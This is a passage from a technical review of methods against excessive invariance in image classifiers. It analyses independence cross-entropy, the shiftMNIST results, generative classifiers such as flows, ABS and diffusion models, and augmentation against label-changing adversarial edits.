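| Independence cross-entropy | 0.38% | 27.7% |

The new loss barely changed clean accuracy, since error rates of 0.39% and 0.38% differ by one image in 10,000. It also made the label much harder to predict from the nuisance variables. But a classifier that sees only $z_n$ is still right almost three times out of four, compared with one time in ten for guessing among the digits.

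Fano's inequality turns that error rate into bits. If some classifier predicts $y$ from $z_n$ with error rate $e$, then

$$H(y\mid z_n)\le h(e)+e\log_2(C-1),$$

where $h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. The first part covers the uncertainty about whether the classifier is right, and the second covers which of the other $C-1$ classes is correct when it is wrong. For $e=0.277$ and ten classes,

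$$H(y\mid z_n)\le0.85+0.277\times3.17\approx1.73\ \text{bits},$$

and so $I(y;z_n)\ge3.32-1.73\approx1.6$ bits. At least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of label information are still in the nuisance variables, against at least 3.28 bits after plain cross-entropy. Both figures are minimums, and a better classifier on $z_n$ could only raise them.

The theorem can tolerate some leftover information. If one keeps the other two premises and lets $I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n)$ be positive, the same steps give

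$$I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_s)\ge I_{\text{adv}}(y;x)-I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n).$$

The guarantee covers at most about 1.7 of the 3.3 bits on MNIST, even if everything else in the theorem holds, because at least 1.6 bits are left over.

The sampled images are more encouraging than this number. When Jacobsen and colleagues repeated metameric sampling after training with the new loss, swapping in another image's nuisance variables changed the digit's style but no longer changed which digit it was. Again, no panel of people rated the images.

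Swapping $z_n$ does not change the digit, yet $z_n$ predicts the digit well. One plausible explanation is that style itself carries label information. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an "8". Some of the remaining 1.6 bits may be harmless information of this kind. If so, driving $I(y;z_n)$ to zero would be undesirable, because it would push such features into the logits, where they could influence the prediction.

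### The premise that rules out synergy

Suppose now that training does reduce $I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n)$ to zero. Much of the theorem then rests on the absence of synergy, and the example with two copies of the label shows how much. Let the network compute

$$z_s=a,\qquad z_n=a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b,$$

where XOR is 0 if its two inputs agree and 1 if they differ. This mapping is invertible, since $b=z_s\ \mathrm{XOR}\ z_n$. On the training data $a$ and $b$ always agree, so $z_n$ is always 0 and carries no information about anything. The logits predict the label perfectly. Both terms of the independence cross-entropy loss are at their optimum, yet the classifier ignores $b$ completely.

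Now let an attacker replace $a$ with a fair coin toss and leave $b$ equal to the true label. Four inputs are possible, all equally likely:

| Input $(a,b)$ | True label | Prediction | $z_n$ | Seen in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The classifier is right half the time, which is chance. The input still determines the label, so $I_{\text{adv}}(y;x)=1$, but $I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_s)=0$ and the theorem's conclusion fails. The second premise is intact, because $z_n$ is 0 or 1 equally often for either label. Only the no-synergy premise breaks: $z_s$ and $z_n$ are each useless alone and together give the label exactly. (If the attacker sets $a$ to 0 instead of randomising it, $z_n$ turns into a copy of $b$, and the second premise fails.)

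This example is a worked check of the premise, not a published result, but a simple network is enough to produce it. One additive coupling layer that subtracts $a$ from $b$ gives $z_n=b-a$, which is zero on every training input. The likelihood term does not prevent this. If both copies carry a little independent Gaussian noise, $b-a$ is normally distributed and unrelated to the label, which is what that term rewards.

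Metameric sampling between ordinary images would also miss the fault. It takes its nuisance values from images like those in training, where $z_n$ is always 0, so every metamer shows two matching copies. The classifier fails only on inputs with $z_n=1$. The reassuring metamers on MNIST are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

The premise can fail even when the shift is chosen carefully, for example by randomising a clue so that it has no connection to the digit. The premise concerns the network's coordinates, and the network can still mix clue and digit in them, as it does here.

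Whether training finds such solutions is unknown. The nearest evidence is in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, where Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained an ordinary 20-layer ResNet on digit images with an added pixel that revealed the class. When they restricted the training digits to a moderately varied subset, the network accurately classified images with both pixel and digit, but not images with only one of them. They interpret this as an entangled representation of the two features. One would expect this behaviour from synergy, but the network was trained with plain cross-entropy, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish synergy from a badly calibrated combination of two separate signals.

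Jeong and colleagues tried to replace the premise with three other conditions: the main and nuisance representations are independent of each other, the nuisance representation holds no label information, and the two together determine the input. The XOR example meets these conditions after the shift, yet the lemma's conclusion is false for it. The last step of their proof requires the nuisance representation to be independent of the label and the main representation taken together, but the conditions only guarantee that it is independent of each separately.

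### Information that the prediction does not use

Even where the theorem's conclusion holds, it concerns only how much information the logits contain, and a classifier whose logits contain the right information can still give the wrong answer. Renaming the values of a variable leaves its mutual information unchanged but can change the prediction, because the classifier always picks the highest logit.

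If the attacker sets $a$ in the XOR network to the opposite of the true label while $b$ stays correct, $z_n$ is always 1. It therefore holds no label information and adds none to the logits. All three premises of the theorem hold, and the logits determine the label exactly, because the true label is always the opposite of the class they favor. But the classifier predicts the class they favor, so it gets every input wrong.

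In practice, logits contain much information that the prediction doesn't use. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) describes reconstructing photographs with high fidelity from only the logits of an ImageNet classifier, even though the predicted class depends only on which logit is largest. So moving label information from $z_n$ into $z_s$ makes it available to the classifier, but a separate test is needed to show that the predictions depend on it.

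### The shiftMNIST tests

Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss on shiftMNIST. In the binary version, each training image contains a single added pixel whose position gives the class, and the test images lack this pixel. In the textured version, each digit class appears on its own background texture during training, and test digits appear on random textures. Either change should have little effect on a classifier that relies on the digit itself.

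The test errors, with a chance level of 90%, were:

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Texture randomised |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | about 88% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the loss, since they share an architecture. Between them, the error falls by 22 percentage points on the binary version and by 14 on the textured one. Jacobsen and colleagues emphasise the larger gains over the ResNet, which are 39 and about 28 points. Replacing the ResNet with the invertible network alone accounts for 17 and 14 of those points, or about half of the improvement on the textured version.

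These are real gains, but the network still classifies the digits poorly. With the new loss, it gets more than a third of them wrong when one pixel is removed, while the same architecture gets fewer than 0.4% of ordinary MNIST digits wrong.

This may be because the loss treats all features that predict the training label alike, whether or not they define the class. The planted pixel predicts the label perfectly and never conflicts with the digit in the training data, so the loss pushes both out of $z_n$ and into the logits. Textures may be harder because a random texture suggests a particular wrong class, while a missing pixel doesn't suggest any class.

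How strongly a network relies on the clue also depends on how uniform the digits are. Wolff and Wolff reproduced the failure on the binary version with cross-entropy, averaging over five training runs. They quote the original result as a drop from 100% to 13% accuracy, which is close to the ResNet's figure for the textured version but does not match its figure for the binary one. They then measured each training digit's distance from its class average in another classifier's hidden activations and kept only the closest digits. As the digits became more uniform, the network relied on them more and on the pixel less. When trained only on digits within 5% of the average, it classified the ordinary MNIST test set with relatively high accuracy and did worse with the pixel alone.

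Wolff and Wolff's result qualifies the diagnosis behind the new loss. Cross-entropy allows a network to stop at one sufficient feature but does not determine which one. They argue that the choice depends on how large a feature is in pixels, how much it varies within its class, how much it overlaps with other classes and how often it is missing. In their earlier tests on synthetic images of coloured circles, shapes and textures, networks preferred features with more pixels and less of each kind of noise. On this account, a single pixel beats the digit, despite being the smallest possible feature, because it never varies. Making digits uniform would not solve the problem in real data, but the experiment shows that the size of the shiftMNIST effect depends on the planted clue and the digits as well as the loss.

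### A successor on larger images

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the independence cross-entropy results. The closest successor is the 2023 method of Jeong and colleagues. They note that the original work stayed at the scale of MNIST, and they attribute the difficulty of scaling up partly to invertible networks. In their version, an ordinary encoder produces a main representation and a nuisance representation, and a decoder has to reconstruct the image from both. The reconstruction loss replaces invertibility. Reconstruction only has to work for images like those in the data set, so the encoder can be designed much more freely. The nuisance representation can also be much smaller than the image.

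Their full loss adds two terms to the reconstruction term and the nuisance classifier. One penalizes how much the main representation retains about the input, and the other pushes the two representations towards independence. Training a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with this loss instead of cross-entropy reduced the error on clean test images from 6.08% to 4.97%, and on images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage from 16.0% to 12.3%.

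How much of this is due to the nuisance classifier? An experiment with a ResNet of 18 layers on CIFAR-10 removed one term at a time:

| Training loss | Clean error | Error on damaged images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full loss | 7.07% | 23.3% |
| Without the nuisance-classifier term | 8.01% | 24.1% |
| Without the reconstruction term | 8.29% | 29.2% |
| Without the independence term | 7.31% | 22.4% |

The nuisance classifier reduced both errors by just under one point. Reconstruction mattered far more for damaged images. Requiring the two representations to be independent slightly hurt performance on damaged images, which fits the paper's argument that the nuisance part should above all be uninformative about the label.

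On ImageNet, the clean error of a small transformer stayed at 25.1%. Its error fell from 70.3% to 67.1% on artistic renditions of the same objects, and from 80.3% to 77.7% on sketches. Another ImageNet test places objects on backgrounds from photographs of other classes, which makes it similar to textured shiftMNIST. Accuracy on that test rose from 77.8% to 80.5%. The effect is small compared with the gains on shiftMNIST, but natural backgrounds are also much less reliable clues than the planted textures were.

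On MNIST, a simple dataset, the method had a clean error of 0.72%, compared with 0.45% for cross-entropy. It reduced the average error on corrupted digits from 34.5% to 29.8%, but it did worse than cross-entropy on some kinds of corruption, such as added stripes.

Jeong and colleagues also swapped nuisance representations between images and decoded the results, much as Jacobsen and colleagues did with metamers. The swap mostly preserved the image's content, whereas with an earlier method, DisenIB, it could change the content completely. This is weaker evidence than a metamer from an invertible network, because such a network provably gives the metamer the same logits that were used to construct it. With a separate decoder, the encoder isn't guaranteed to map the decoded image back to the main representation that went into it.

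### What nobody has tested

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated excessive invariance on ImageNet but trained with the new loss only on MNIST and its shifted versions. It is still unknown whether the original min-max training is stable with 1,000 classes and 150,000 outputs. The 2023 results do not resolve this because they used a different architecture and additional loss terms.

They also did not report how the trained network performs against sensitivity attacks. This matters because the loss makes more features available to the classifier, and an attacker can use any feature that can change a prediction. Results for the successor are somewhat reassuring. Jeong and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and for which its prediction provably stays the same under every change up to a given size. They obtained the guarantee by averaging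 predictions over random noise. At a radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 56.8%, against 39.6% for a version trained without the nuisance and reconstruction terms. No comparable figure exists for the independence cross-entropy loss itself.

The most direct test of either method would use inputs whose correct class has changed. The benchmarks in the 2023 paper use inputs that either keep their class or show objects that belong to none of the known classes. The human-labelled digits of Tramèr and colleagues would suit the original loss, but they appeared after it, and there seem to be no published results on them for a network trained with that loss.

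Testing with only one kind of label-changing edit can miss excessive invariance. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) examines networks that solve problems on graphs, where a program can compute the correct answer after any edit without a human panel. Training the networks to ignore irrelevant edits also weakened their response when a newly attached piece of graph changed the answer, while their scores on unedited graphs stayed near 0.998. Answer-changing edits inside the original graph did not reveal this loss, so testing with those alone would have suggested that the networks' sensitivity was intact.

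## Generative classifiers that must model the whole image

Cross-entropy lets a network ignore anything that it does not need for predicting the label. A generative classifier has a harder task. It learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of an image given its class, and then classifies a new image by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}p(x\mid k)\,p(k)}.$$

A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$ and, if all classes are equally common, chooses the class under which the image is most probable. If the model ignores part of a digit, it predicts that part badly and its training loss rises. It should therefore be less prone to excessive invariance than a discriminative classifier, which learns $p(y\mid x)$ directly. However, this argument is weaker than it looks, and the one generative method that researchers have tested on label-changing edits did poorly.

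### The two-feature example again

In the earlier example, where an accidental clue $a$ and the defining feature $b$ both match the label in training, a discriminative classifier can rely on $a$ alone. A generative model that gives both values of $b$ equal probability, whatever the label, assigns each training input a probability of at most one half. This adds one bit per input to its loss, which it can remove by learning that $b$ matches the label.

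Now let both features be slightly unreliable, so that $a$ disagrees with the label at rate $e_a$ and $b$ at rate $e_b$, independently of each other. An attacker takes the input $(0,0)$ and changes only $b$, which makes the true label 1. The generative classifier compares the two classes by

$$\log\frac{p(0,1\mid y=0)}{p(0,1\mid y=1)}=\log\frac{1-e_a}{e_a}-\log\frac{1-e_b}{e_b}.$$

With $e_a=10\%$ and $e_b=1\%$, the result is $2.2-4.6=-2.4$, and the classifier correctly switches to class 1. But if the clue is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the result is $6.9-4.6=2.3$, and the classifier makes an invariance error. It has learned both features, but it trusts the more consistent one. (A missing clue, like the deleted pixel in shiftMNIST, would count equally against every class and leave the decision to the digit.)

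In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) found the same preference in a larger toy problem. Their inputs had one core feature, one clue that matched the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, put almost no weight on the clue after as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, relied on the clue until it had thousands of examples. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary test data and inputs where the clue was misleading.

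The calculation above assumed that the model predicts each feature from the class alone. A more flexible model can use $p(a,b\mid y)=p(a\mid y)\,p(b\mid a,y)$, predicting $a$ from the class and then $b$ from both. Since $a$ and $b$ always match in the original example, the model can predict $b$ by copying $a$ and still minimize its training loss. After the attacker changes $b$, the mismatch is equally improbable under both classes, so the predicted label depends only on $a$ and doesn't change. A model can therefore account for every feature without connecting every feature to the class. If it predicts $b$ first and then $a$, the predicted label depends only on $b$ instead.

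### The label is worth very few bits

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, raised a more practical objection, which is that an image's likelihood hardly depends on its label. The average loss of a generative model of images and labels splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)]+\mathbb{E}[-\log p(y\mid x)].$$

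If a model ignores the class and gives all $C$ classes equal probability, the second term is only $\log_2 C$ bits, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. The CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or more than 10,000 bits in total. Learning the label perfectly would therefore improve the loss by about 0.03%, and a slightly better model of fur or grass could easily improve it by more.

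They tested this with a normalizing flow, an invertible network of coupling layers that gives exact likelihoods. Trained on likelihood alone, it classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Adding a classification loss raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 83.2%. Confining the class to a few outputs, much like the split into $z_s$ and $z_n$, and giving those outputs extra weight raised it to 84.0%. Both changes made the likelihood slightly worse, from 3.47 bits per value to 3.54 and 3.53 respectively.

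To test whether irrelevant detail caused the problem, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds cut from CIFAR-10 photographs. The flow, trained with the additional classification loss, still classified 98% of the digits correctly. On plain MNIST, it assigned linear blends of two digits a lower likelihood than real images, as it should. But with photographic backgrounds, it assigned blends a higher likelihood on average than real images, as it did on CIFAR-10 itself.

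This also weakens the defence against sensitivity attacks. An attack that searches between two images, adapted to avoid low-likelihood regions, always succeeded on CIFAR-10 but never on MNIST. Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a model can match the data distribution arbitrarily closely and still be vulnerable to small, undetectable attacks on about half of all inputs.

### The information bottleneck loss

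If the label has too little influence on the likelihood, an obvious remedy is to give it more. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) derives a loss that does this from the information bottleneck, a principle for learning a representation $z$ that retains little about the input $x$ but much about the label $y$. The objective is to minimise $I(x;z)-\beta I(y;z)$, where $\beta$ sets the importance of the label.

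An invertible network retains all the information in its input, which makes $I(x;z)$ infinite. The method therefore adds very weak noise $\epsilon$ to each image, so that the network can lose a little information by amplifying the noise. The network loses far less information than a discriminative bottleneck does, and it remains a generative model.

The outputs $z=F(x+\epsilon)$ follow a Gaussian mixture, with one round cluster per class around a learned centre $\mu_y$. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_X-\beta\mathcal{L}_Y$, where

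$$\mathcal{L}_X=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sum_k p(k)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_k,I)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right|\right],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_Y=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_y,I)}{\sum_k p(k)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_k,I)}\right].$$

$\mathcal{L}_X$ measures how improbable the image is when its class is unknown. $\mathcal{L}_Y$ is the log-probability of the correct class, so maximising it is the same as minimising cross-entropy. At $\beta=1$ the two sums over classes cancel, which leaves the ordinary loss $-\log p(x\mid y)$ up to a constant. This loss pulls each image towards the centre of its own class but does not push it away from the centres of other classes, and the centres tend to collapse together. With a larger $\beta$, the loss also pushes each image away from the other centres.

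The effect on accuracy was large. The table also gives the bits needed to encode each colour value, where fewer means a better generative model:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| β = 1 (plain likelihood) | 38.25% | 4.81 | 2.08% | 4.82 |
| β ≈ 307 | not given | not given | 57.43% | 4.94 |
| β = 3,072 | 89.73% | 5.25 | not given | not given |
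| $\mathcal{L}_Y$ only | 91.28% | 17.27 | 66.22% | 18.44 |
| Ordinary ResNet | 93.49% | none | 70.73% | none |

On CIFAR-100, weights of 3,072 and above gave almost the same results as $\mathcal{L}_Y$ alone. The best compromise on CIFAR-10 was 3.8 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet.

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, extended the method to ImageNet with a flow modelled on the 50-layer ResNet. Their $\beta$ includes a constant factor, so its values are not comparable with those above. The last column scores errors on images with noise, blur and similar damage, and lower is better:

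| Training | Top-1 accuracy | Bits per value | Corruption error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| β = 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 | 98.5 |
| β = 4 | 73.69% | 8.72 | 88.2 |
| β = 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 | 83.1 |
| $\mathcal{L}_Y$ only | 76.27% | 47.01 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | none | 78.2 |

Only models that were poor at generating images nearly closed the gap to the ResNet. A flow trained without labels needed 2.59 bits per value. The more generative classifiers also performed worse on damaged images, although they were often better at flagging them as abnormal. Standard sensitivity attacks needed changes about twice as large as those needed against the ResNet.

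A large $\beta$ may weaken the objective's protection against excessive invariance, because most of the pressure to classify correctly then comes from cross-entropy, which a network can satisfy with a few features. $\mathcal{L}_X$ still requires a model of the whole image, but it does not involve the label. In the two-feature example, a model could satisfy $\mathcal{L}_X$ by learning that $a$ and $b$ match, and $\mathcal{L}_Y$ by predicting the class from $a$ alone.

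An experiment on text by Li and colleagues suggests that modelling the whole input is not enough, and that the model must predict the input from the class. They trained a transformer to detect toxic comments and measured its accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst. A version that predicted only the label scored 35.7%, and one that predicted the text and then the label scored 35.4%. Putting the label first, so that the model predicted the text from the label, raised the score to 61.4% but lowered clean accuracy from about 91% to 79.8%. The last two versions model the same joint distribution of text and label and differ only in the order of prediction.

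Samples from Ardizzone and colleagues' flow also suggest that it ignores some image content. The images it generated for the class "frog" showed only texture, so the researchers conclude that it recognises frogs by texture alone. If so, changing a frog's shape but not its texture would produce an invariance error. However, Li and colleagues caution that a generative classifier can use a feature that its samples do not show.

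### ABS on the human-labelled digits

The only generative classifiers with published results on the human-labelled MNIST set are two versions of ABS ("analysis by synthesis"). *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) presents ABS as a defence against sensitivity attacks. For each class, ABS trains a separate variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from a short list of hidden numbers. To classify an image, it searches by gradient descent for the hidden numbers that best explain the image under each class's network, then compares the resulting likelihoods (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review). The other version, Binary-ABS, first turns every pixel black or white.

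Tramèr and colleagues measured how often these models gave the new human label on edits that had changed it:

| Edits | Undefended network | ABS | Binary-ABS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $\ell_0$ | 80% | 58% | 47% |
| $\ell_\infty$, ε = 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| $\ell_\infty$, ε = 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 8% |

Both generative models did worse than the undefended network on all three sets. Neither used adversarial training, so adversarial training cannot be the cause. At ε = 0.4, Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% on the usual measure, which assumes that every edited image keeps its original label, but its labels matched people's on only 8% of the edits that had changed the label.

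Binary-ABS probably fails on the $\ell_\infty$ edits because its preprocessing converts every pixel to black or white, rather than because it learned $p(x\mid y)$ badly. If the cut-off is mid-grey, a black pixel raised by 0.4 is still converted to black, and a white pixel lowered by 0.4 is still converted to white. The conversion therefore erases most of the edit before the generative model receives the image.

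No such step explains the results for ABS. The likelihood objection may apply here too, since an edit that turns one digit into another can leave most pixels unchanged. The evidence is limited, though, because on the ε = 0.3 edits, 14% and 33% correspond to about three and seven images out of 21. The comparison also depends on the baseline, since the weaker undefended network in the 2019 version of the study did no better than ABS. The results count against the claim that a generative model avoids invariance errors by design, but they don't show that all generative classifiers are worse than ordinary ones.

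ABS also did not scale. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Diffusion and autoregressive classifiers

Much stronger generative models have since revived the idea. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To classify with one, Li and colleagues mix random noise $\epsilon$ into the image at various strengths $t$, ask the network to predict the noise on the assumption of each class in turn, and choose the class with the smallest average error:

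$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|^2.$$

This score weights all noise levels equally, unlike the model's true likelihood bound. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) reports that one diffusion model classified 75.1% of ImageNet test images correctly with equal weights and 66.3% with the true bound. This supports Fetaya and colleagues' diagnosis that likelihood is a poor guide to the class, but a classifier can get around the problem by using a different score. Better image generation does not guarantee better classification either. In one family of autoregressive models, the larger version generated better images but was 8 percentage points less accurate as a classifier.

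Li and colleagues trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on five data sets with misleading clues. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. Accuracy under shift in the table means accuracy on the worst-served group, on data from a new source, or both:

| Data set | Clean accuracy, cross-entropy | Clean accuracy, generative | Under shift, cross-entropy | Under shift, best discriminative method | Under shift, generative |
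|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best under shift every time, although on CelebA it beat simple rebalancing of the training data by only half a point. Li and colleagues also measured the gradient from typical examples during training on CivilComments. It soon vanished for the discriminative model, as one would expect once a clue is enough to predict the label, but not for the generative model.

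Generative classifiers do not always have this advantage. When Sudakov and colleagues trained transformers on Camelyon, their diffusion classifiers scored 58.6% and 52.5% on slides from a new hospital, about the same as cross-entropy at 58.1% and 53.8%. On CelebA, generative classifiers again clearly outperformed cross-entropy on the group with the lowest accuracy.

Their own method is autoregressive. It divides an image into 256 tokens and predicts each from the class and the tokens before it. The same chain of predictions allowed the flexible model in the two-feature example to ignore $b$. Sudakov and colleagues found signs of a similar problem. Tokens became less informative about the class once the model had seen about 70 others, perhaps because it could then predict them from their neighbours. To counter this, they repeat the calculation with the tokens in different random orders and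 average the log-likelihoods, so that each part of the image sometimes comes early.

Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.0% with one random order to 76.9% with 20. A model trained on one fixed order reached 70.1%. With 20 orders, the evidence for the correct class also covered more of the object's shape instead of a few parts. A larger and slightly improved version reached 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion model and 82.7% for DINOv2, a strong discriminative system. This version scored higher than DINOv2 on sketches (45.9% to 35.4%) but lower on a set of especially difficult photographs (23.3% to 34.5%).

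These experiments change the background, style or source of an image but not its class, so they test whether a classifier relies on misleading clues and don't measure invariance errors. A classifier that relies less on such clues should rely more on the features that define the class, but only edits that change those features can confirm this. There seem to be no published results on such edits for flows, diffusion models or autoregressive classifiers, even on the human-labelled digits, which have been public since 2020.

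The amount of computation may be one reason, since most of these classifiers must evaluate every class separately. A diffusion model typically needs 100 to 250 network passes per class, or at least 100,000 for one ImageNet image unless it rules out unlikely classes early. The autoregressive method with 20 orders is up to 25 times faster than diffusion but still needs 20,000 passes. Flows need far less computation because one pass gives the distances to all class centres. Mackowiak and colleagues report that theirs needs about twice as much as a ResNet-50. Training is less of an obstacle, since Li and colleagues trained each of their models on a single GPU in two to three days, without edited images or extra labels.

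Sudakov and colleagues suggest training an ordinary classifier to imitate a generative one, which would avoid the extra computation for each prediction. This might also bring back the excessive invariance, because the ordinary classifier would again need only enough information from each image to predict an output.

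## Training on images with varied nuisances and changed labels

The methods described so far change a network's loss or architecture, whereas augmentation adds edited copies of the images to the training set. Two forms of augmentation can be used against excessive invariance. Nuisance augmentation varies something irrelevant to the class, such as a digit's position, and keeps the label, so that the network cannot use that feature in place of the digit. Label-flipping augmentation edits the digit until it becomes a different one and gives the image the new label. On MNIST, each form partly reversed the harm done by adversarial training, but neither made a strongly defended network as accurate as an undefended one on digits whose class had changed.

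### A feature that is too robust

Adversarial training on MNIST hardly reduces accuracy, even when the bound is large enough to turn a "3" into a "5" and the network is therefore trained on some wrong labels. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test images, its prediction is correct and stays the same under every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 0.4. On their 100 automated edits of that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human panel on only 63%. On the 50 edits made by hand, it matched the panel on 12%. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is useful only if no change of size 0.4 alters the digit.

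To explain how such a network can still do well on ordinary test data, they constructed a toy problem. A hidden variable $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input consists of $d+2$ numbers:

$$x_1=\frac z2,\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z&\text{with probability }\frac{1+1/k}{2}\\[2pt]-z&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right).$$

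The oracle's label is the sign of $x_1$, and the constant $k$ controls how strongly the other features correlate with it. In the real world $k$ is large. At $k=100$, for instance, $x_2$ matches the class 50.5% of the time, which makes it almost useless for predicting the class. People who compile datasets centre the digits and discard unusual examples, which reduces the variation in irrelevant features and so strengthens their correlation with the class. The toy problem represents this by lowering $k$ to $1+\alpha$ for some small $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, $x_2$ matches the class in 95.5% of examples. A small share $\delta$ of the training labels is also wrong.

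Now take an input with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1$, and let an attacker lower both numbers:

| | Original | Lowered by 0.51 | Lowered by 0.99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $x_1$ | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.49 |
| $x_2$ | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| True label, sign of $x_1$ | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Prediction from the sign of $x_2$ | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A change larger than 0.5 can reverse the true label, but even a change of 0.99 cannot reverse the sign of $x_2$. The usual measure of robust accuracy assumes that labels never change, so a classifier that uses only $x_2$ scores about 95% at $\varepsilon=0.99$. Yet for every input, there is a change within the bound after which this classifier disagrees with the oracle.

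Adversarial training at $\varepsilon=0.99$ would favour this classifier, because $x_2$ is the only useful feature left. The attacker can reverse $x_1$, and the averages of the remaining features differ from zero by only $1/\sqrt d$. Training can succeed because the two possible values of $x_2$ are 2 apart, so changing both by 0.99 cannot make them equal. MNIST is similar because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Two different digits usually differ by almost the full brightness range at some pixel, so changing both images by 0.4 cannot make them equal either. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST would not contain their edited digits. Their example of a real feature like $x_2$ is the number of bright pixels, which helps to predict an "8" and is robust to $\ell_\infty$ noise of 0.4.

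They also use the toy problem to explain sensitivity errors, but this half of the argument is wrong as printed. They state that the most accurate classifier on the tidied data gives some weight to $x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}$, so a tiny change to all of these features at once can reverse its prediction. However, $x_1$ reveals $z$ exactly, and the wrong labels occur independently of the other features, so the most accurate classifier uses $x_1$ alone. No change below 0.5 can reverse its prediction. A footnote mentions that $x_1$ could be made hard to learn, which might repair the argument. The error does not affect the result about $x_2$.

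### Randomizing the irrelevant features

A developer who knows that only $x_1$ matters can add copies of each input in which $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and the remaining features also vary freely. A classifier that uses $x_2$ is right only half the time on these copies.

If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, adversarial training has a good solution, the sign of $x_1$, which matches the given label in all but a fraction $\delta$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.99, it has no good solution, because the attacker can always reverse the sign of $x_1$. No classifier then does better than one that gives every input the same label, which is right half the time. Training at this bound would have appeared to succeed without the augmentation, but now it fails visibly, so the developer learns that the bound is too large.

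Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST with small rotations and shifts, which do not change what digit an image shows. For each training image, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and trained the network on the most damaging result. This takes ten times as many attack steps as ordinary adversarial training. At perturbation bounds of 0.25 and above, training converged only if they started the bound at 0.2 and raised it by 0.05 every five passes through the data.

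As the toy problem predicts, robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the bound grew. The networks trained with augmentation also agreed with people more often on the successful $\ell_\infty$ edits of size 0.4 than networks trained without it. At large bounds, however, they still did worse than an undefended network. (On the same edits, the main comparison in the paper gives 51% agreement for an undefended network and 16% for one trained with PGD at 0.3.)

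The test favours this augmentation because the program that made the edits also rotates and shifts digits. A better result might require a different augmentation. Rotating or shifting a digit barely changes its number of bright pixels, so a network could still use the one overly robust feature that Tramèr and colleagues name. Varying the thickness of the strokes would weaken that feature more directly, but they report no such experiment. Augmentation is difficult in general because someone has to know which features are irrelevant and be able to vary them without changing which digit the image shows.

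### Making a digit that changes class

Label-flipping augmentation does not require a list of irrelevant features. It does require images that have really changed class, together with their new labels.

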